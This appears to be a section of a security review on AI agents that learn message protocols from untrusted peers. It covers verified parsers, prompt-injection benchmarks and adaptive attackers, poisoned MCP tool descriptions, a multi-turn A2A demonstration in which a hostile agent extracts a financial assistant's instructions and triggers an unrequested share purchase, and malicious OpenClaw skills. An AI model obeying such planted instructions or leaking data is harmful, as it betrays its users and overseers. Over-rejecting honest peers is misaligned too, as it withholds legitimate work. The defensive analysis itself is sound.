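A large number of successful tests is reassuring only if they resemble the messages that will follow. Suppose a routine fails on a proportion *p* of messages, and an agent tests it on *n* messages chosen at random from those it will receive. The chance that every test passes is:

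(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A routine that fails on 1% of messages has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. An agent that sees 300 successes can therefore be fairly confident that the routine fails on fewer than 1% of messages. This reasoning does not hold for a hostile peer, which does not choose the test cases or the later messages at random. Even if only one permitted message in a billion triggers a bug, an attacker who knows which one can send it.

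Alice's agent would learn more from tests that it writes itself and does not share with Bob. *CornerCase* (2026) shows how a model could help. The method extracts rules from a specification, such as a field's maximum length, then generates test cases at or just beyond each limit. These tests revealed 42 bugs and inconsistencies in software for some of the internet's main protocols (HTTP, DNS, BGP, SMTP and QUIC). They revealed up to 22 times as many anomalies as tests that a model wrote in a single step.

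The bugs included missing checks, commands accepted in the wrong order, and misread rules. Similar tests for the weather protocol might use an empty location or 29 February in a non-leap year. However, tests based on the document cannot check a limit that the document omits. Alice's agent would have to set its own limits, perhaps 100 characters for a location.

It could also send random, malformed messages to the routine in a sandbox. These tests need no agreement from Bob, because a safe routine should reject any malformed message without crashing or running indefinitely. They would catch some crashes, but not a routine that returns a forecast for the wrong day.

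If Alice's agent takes part in joint tests, it should check each proposed case against the document and should not loosen a check just to make one of Bob's cases pass.

### Parsers generated from a formal description

A proof can cover every possible message, not just the sample covered by tests. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, generates parsers in C with such proofs, which a computer can check. A programmer describes the message format in a small language called 3D, listing each field, its size and any rules that connect fields.

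For example, suppose a request contained one byte stating the length of the location, then the location itself, then a ten-character date. The description could require the length *L* to be between 1 and 100 and the whole message to occupy exactly 1 + *L* + 10 bytes. EverParse's proofs establish that the parser:

- never reads outside the message
- never makes an arithmetic error such as an overflow when it calculates a length
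- accepts exactly the messages that the description allows
- never reads the same part of a message twice, so an attacker cannot change a value between the check and its use

The developers reported in 2022 that the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, had used their parsers for the past year. The parsers had replaced handwritten code and handled nearly 100 kinds of message across four protocols. Most of the work was for Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual computers on one machine.

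The proofs are automatic, so the main work is writing the description. Programmers have to learn a new language, 3D, and express every rule precisely, including rules that an existing standard may state only in prose or leave out. 3D is also for binary formats, while most agent protocols use JSON.

Researchers at Microsoft presented 3DGen in 2024 to reduce this cost with language models. It works in four steps:

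1. Models read an informal specification, and sometimes sample messages, and write a description in 3D.
2. EverParse checks the description, and the models correct any errors it reports.
3. Another program uses logical analysis to generate test messages, including ones that two plausible descriptions would treat differently.
4. An outside reference, such as existing software for the same format, indicates which messages are valid. The models revise their description until it gives the same answers.

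In tests on 20 internet standard formats, 3DGen produced parsers with EverParse's guarantees. The third step would be particularly useful to agents. If one draft limited locations to 100 characters and another had no limit, the program could produce a request with a 101-character location and ask which draft was right.

A new protocol has no existing software that could be used to answer that question. Bob's answers would be no more reliable than the agreed cases in ANP's joint testing. Alice's owner or a trusted reviewer would have to answer it, at least for the important fields.

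A 2025 project extended EverParse's methods to CBOR, a binary format that can represent much the same data as JSON. Its tool, EverCDDL, takes a description in CDDL, a standard language for describing CBOR messages, and produces verified parsers in C or Rust, along with code for writing messages. It first checks that the description cannot give one message two interpretations. The researchers used it to build verified software for signing data, among other applications. Agents that negotiated a CBOR format could use this approach without learning 3D, but they would still need a correct description.

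If the description is wrong, the parser will be wrong in the same way. It will still not read outside the message, so a forgotten length rule could not cause another Heartbleed in the parser itself. But if Bob's description allows negative rainfall or swaps the two temperature fields, the proof will show only that the parser follows that description. The code that uses the parsed values may also have bugs. It could fail on a valid place name or treat one as a command, as Log4j did with text it logged.

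Verified generation therefore makes most sense when someone other than the peer can check the description. A short list of fields and limits is much easier to review than a parser's C code, and owners could reuse a reviewed description with many peers.

### Guidance for agents that read standards

Specification writers can also make it easier for agents to implement a protocol correctly. *Agent Considerations* (Steele and Birkholz, 2025) proposes that internet standards include a section written for coding agents. It recommends a complete formal description of every message format, using CDDL for CBOR and an equivalent language for JSON. It also recommends using the same name for a field throughout and giving examples that start with the simplest valid message and progress to harder cases and errors. Agents could then use the examples as tests while they write the code.

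Alice and Bob's document, with its single worked example, would fall well short of this advice. A formal description could also serve as input to a tool such as EverCDDL.

For security, the proposal also recommends that developers run the generated code in a sandbox, keep the checks on a model's output separate from the model, and test those checks with inputs designed to make them fail. Steele and Birkholz want people to screen drafts for prompt injection before giving them to an agent, especially when the rest of the process is automatic.

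The proposal was an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force and never became a standard. In February 2026, Orie Steele wrote on the organisation's mailing list that he and Birkholz had worked on it at a hackathon with a lot of help from AI, "and I think it shows". They let it expire that May without revising it.

The proposal's advice on writing clear specifications assumes that the author wants the code to be safe. A hostile peer could write a description and examples that agree with each other but are all wrong, as with a misleading CBCL dialect. A section addressed to coding agents would also give that peer an obvious place to put harmful instructions. The proposal's own sample of such a section consists entirely of a joke prompt injection that asks for a picture of a unicorn.

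## Whether a model can recognise a hostile specification

Steele and Birkholz recommend that a person screen each document for prompt injection. An agent that learns protocols from untrusted peers without supervision has nobody to do this, so a model has to. It could be the model that will follow the document or a second one that reviews it first.

### Which instructions belong to a protocol

If a web page contains an instruction for an agent to forward email, the instruction itself is a sign of an attack, because a web page doesn't need to include instructions for agents. Protocol documents normally contain instructions, so the agent has to identify any that go beyond what the protocol requires.

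Whether an instruction goes too far depends on the task. It is normal to ask for a passport number when booking a flight, but very odd when providing a weather forecast. A postcode is harder to judge, because it might make the forecast more accurate or might just tell Bob more about Alice's customers than he needs. To judge such requests, the model has to know what Alice wants, what she would rather keep private, and what weather services usually ask for. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would be little help, since the same sentence can be harmless in one document and harmful in another. David C warns against such filters even for ordinary prompt injection, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

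Some documents are harmful because of what they leave out. Alice and Bob's document, for example, sets no maximum length for a location, so a model searching for hostile sentences would find none. Wu and colleagues' coding agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on a policy missing from the specification. A model might do better if its owner wrote it a list of what every document must state.

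Rejecting honest documents also causes problems. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is hostile, and that a model rejects 97% of hostile documents and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 documents, it would reject 97 hostile ones and 999 honest ones, so about nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. An owner who had to check each rejection would probably soon start overruling the model.

### The case for relying on the model

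The best argument for using a model is that it can interpret what a document means. Neither CBCL's rules nor a hash or signature can detect that a "cancel-order" template places an order, but a model that reads both the name and the template may well detect it. Models have also become much harder to deceive, at least in the tests their developers publish.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models in its public competitions. The attacks tried to make the agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money.

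A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5, an earlier model. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other companies' models, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools. Reading a peer's document is probably more like coding or calling tools. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's protections against prompt injection, but with general filters for dangerous requests on. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra protections.

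These rates are far lower than a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The attacks differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Anthropic also adds two layers of monitoring in many of its products. Programs it calls probes inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them, and a classifier checks the model's own actions before they take effect. In a test of browser agents with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without these layers and never with them.

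The second layer would probably help less with protocols. When a deceived browser agent sends private files to a stranger, the action looks wrong. An agent that accepts a bad protocol document and writes a routine from it takes the same steps as it would with a good document, and the harm may come only when the routine runs.

OpenAI's models also scored highly for resisting indirect prompt injection, meaning injection through material that a model reads during a task. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the system card for two models that ChatGPT began to use on 7 October. According to Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. The tests used OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, which the company also uses to train models against such attacks, so the scores may partly reflect practice against the same kind of attacker.

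Sol scored 99.99% on a separate test of the instruction hierarchy, the order in which a model should prioritise instructions from its developer, its user and other text. A model that respects this order will obey Alice when Bob's document contradicts her. But the hierarchy gives less guidance when Bob's document asks for something Alice has never mentioned, because the request doesn't conflict with anything she said.

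OpenAI also found that its models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. A model that made the same mistake with protocol documents would reject honest peers.

VentureBeat compared several developers' safety reports in 2026 and found no published prompt-injection evaluation for Google's Gemini 3 models. It also noted that OpenAI had given a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks on connected services, whereas Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. Outside testers have filled some of the gap for Google. The security company PromptArmor, which tests agents on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark to have recorded successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

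### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks shows how a model handles methods that people have already tried. Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that, on the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. In the September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Some other test conditions also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

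An attacker that learns from its failures makes a bigger difference. Gray Swan has built an automated one called Shade. It trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then used it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering:

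| Model | First version of Shade | Stronger version | Stronger version, with probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 appeared much safer than Fable 5 against the first version but slightly less safe against the stronger one, so an owner who relied on the first results could have chosen the less safe model. The probes blocked most of the stronger attacks on three of the four models, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1.

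In the stronger test of Fable 5.1, every successful attack was on a request handled by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software passes a request to that model when a filter detects possible cybersecurity content, which happened with about 64% of the requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This is good evidence that the newer model is more robust, although the filter may have removed some of the attacks that would have been hardest for it to resist. An agent's owner also needs to know which model reads a peer's document, since it may not be the one the owner selected.

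Anthropic considers these conditions unusually favourable to the attacker. Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers usually do not know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. A peer in a negotiation is somewhere between the two, because it does not know how Alice's agent is set up but can talk to the agent directly and see how it responds.

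*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) also supports the concern about adaptive attackers. The researchers tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

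People can also find weaknesses that a fixed test misses. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a Gray Swan competition that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes helped to prepare. The 464 participants had to take control of an agent without its user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time. This competition is more relevant to protocols than many other tests because participants had to stay unnoticed, and a hostile peer would also want the exchange to appear normal.

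### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to run data as a command, was once among the most common ways to break into websites. It peaked around 2010 and is now rare, which could suggest that prompt injection will also disappear once developers learn good habits.

David C considers that comparison dangerous because a language model, unlike a database, cannot keep commands and data apart. Developers try to create a similar separation in models by training them to prioritise certain instructions, marking outside text as data, or running a detector. He thinks these methods can make attacks rarer but cannot rule them out.

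He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He still recommends marking outside text and keeping logs, since failed tool calls might reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. He says a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI similarly admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

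Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough for a protocol document. Alice's agent could describe the protocol but not follow it if it treated the whole document as data, and treating the document as instructions would give Bob control over everything it mentions. Using the document is more like installing a stranger's software than reading a stranger's web page, because the whole file consists of instructions and the user has to decide whether to allow what they do. Developers have never found a general way to recognise malicious software by reading it, which is one reason they also run untrusted software in sandboxes.

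### Poisoned tool descriptions

The tool descriptions that MCP servers provide resemble protocol documents more closely than web pages do. A model is supposed to follow a description's instructions for using the tool. A poisoned description also contains text that its author added to make the agent do something else.

MCP Security Bench, published in October 2025, covers 12 kinds of attack on MCP agents, including poisoned descriptions, misleading tool names and harmful replies from tools. Its developers tested nine models with 405 tools and 2,000 attacks. The models that did best at ordinary tasks were often the easiest to attack, because they were also better at calling tools and following instructions.

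MCPTox, from August 2025, tests how agents respond to poisoned tool descriptions. It has 1,312 test cases, built from 353 tools on 45 working MCP servers. An attack could work without the agent calling the poisoned tool. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, with 72.8% of attacks succeeding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. These low refusal rates mean that the models rarely identified a description as hostile and stopped. They do not mean that all the other attacks succeeded, since an agent can also ignore the added text and carry on with its task.

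All these models are now old, and those of late 2026 would probably do much better. However, the 0.0% for Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's tool-calling scenarios does not establish that it can recognise a hostile specification, because the attacker in those tests hides an instruction in material the agent handles during a task, such as an email. Unlike an email, a tool description may legitimately contain instructions for the agent. A fair comparison would test the same current models on both kinds of text.

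A poisoned description can come from the provider the user meant to choose, so checking the provider's identity would not be enough here, although it could have prevented the errors in the payment test.

### A hostile A2A agent over several turns

A tool description is fixed when the model reads it, but a peer can respond to what the agent says. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated how a hostile agent could exploit this over A2A. In the demonstration, a financial assistant could look up a user's investments and buy shares for them. It passed requests for market news to a research assistant, which the researchers had made hostile.

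In one demonstration, before answering a request for news, the research assistant asked the financial assistant a series of questions that seemed to be about the task. By the end, the financial assistant had disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant sent extra requirements before delivering the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The user received a normal news summary both times. The extra messages appeared in the developer's view, but an ordinary chat window would probably not have shown them.

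The researchers found no flaw in A2A itself. The attack worked because the financial assistant trusted the agent it had contacted and A2A lets an agent continue a conversation during a task. They consider MCP less exposed because its servers usually answer each call separately and do not use a model to decide what to send.

Palo Alto Networks gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The company had not seen the attack in real use, and it sells products that protect against such attacks.

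Negotiating a protocol requires this sort of exchange. In Agora and ANP, a peer is supposed to ask questions, add requirements and propose changes over several rounds. One defence the researchers recommend is to record the purpose of the original request and end the conversation if the peer moves away from it. This would suit a request for news, where a question about the user's portfolio is clearly off the subject, but it would be harder to apply to a negotiation, where the peer has good reasons to raise matters the agent did not think of.

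Their main recommendation is that a person approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence, such as a phone notification. That could have stopped the share purchase, but the leak would have been harder to stop this way because each answer looked like an ordinary reply to a question.

### OpenClaw skills and Moltbook

Many agents already learn new abilities from text that strangers publish. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in January 2026, can install add-ons called skills, which are folders containing plain-language instructions and sometimes programs. Users can share skills through a public registry called ClawHub, much as Agora's agents share protocol documents through databases.

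Criminals soon used the ClawHub registry to spread malware. In early February 2026, the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Many included instructions to first install another program, which was malware that steals passwords and other data. ClawHub later began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, but OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that a well-hidden prompt injection might still get through.

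The case confirms that attackers will put harmful instructions in a registry that agents use. It is weaker evidence about models, because many of the instructions were addressed to the person setting up the skill. Koi also counted malicious skills, not infected computers.

AI agents joined Moltbook, a social network for them that opened in late January 2026, by reading a file of instructions from its website. The instructions included returning every few hours to download new instructions and follow them. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the site's owner, or anyone who broke into the site, could therefore send new orders to every agent that had joined. An Agora agent can check a protocol document it downloads against a hash, but Moltbook's agents accepted whatever the site was serving at the time.

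Researchers at the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change Moltbook's database, which held about 1.5 million access tokens for agents and 35,000 email addresses. Outsiders could also alter posts that other agents would read. Moltbook fixed the vulnerability after Wiz reported it. Wiz's findings did not show that anyone had used it to give agents harmful orders.

The OpenClaw worm that O'Connor cites is also a demonstrated weakness, since it spread in a researchers' test.

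### Tests of hostile protocol negotiation

In February 2026, *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* reviewed earlier research and concluded that studies of Agora and ANP lacked rigorous security assessments and experiments with attackers. Its own experiment covered only MCP.

Some related tests exist, but none measures how often a current model would accept a protocol document that asks for more than its task requires, or fail to notice the absence of a limit that the author left out on purpose. Du and colleagues attacked the connection between Agora and ANP agents, for example by replaying old messages, but did not give an agent a harmful document. O'Connor gave CBCL hostile definitions, but ordinary software judged them rather than a model. Anthropic and OpenAI measure how often a model obeys an instruction that does not belong in the material it is reading.

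They also don't show what happens after the model reads the document. A model might notice that a field has no maximum length and still write a routine that sets no limit. It might also reject a bad proposal in the first round of a negotiation and accept a slightly altered version in the fifth. Researchers would need to examine the finished routines as well as the model's opinion of the document, and test whole negotiations as well as single documents.

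OpenAI has started to test how its models respond to other agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on unintended engagement with messages from outside agents. But an agent learning a protocol has to engage with its peer, so a test of such agents would also have to count the honest peers that the model turned away.
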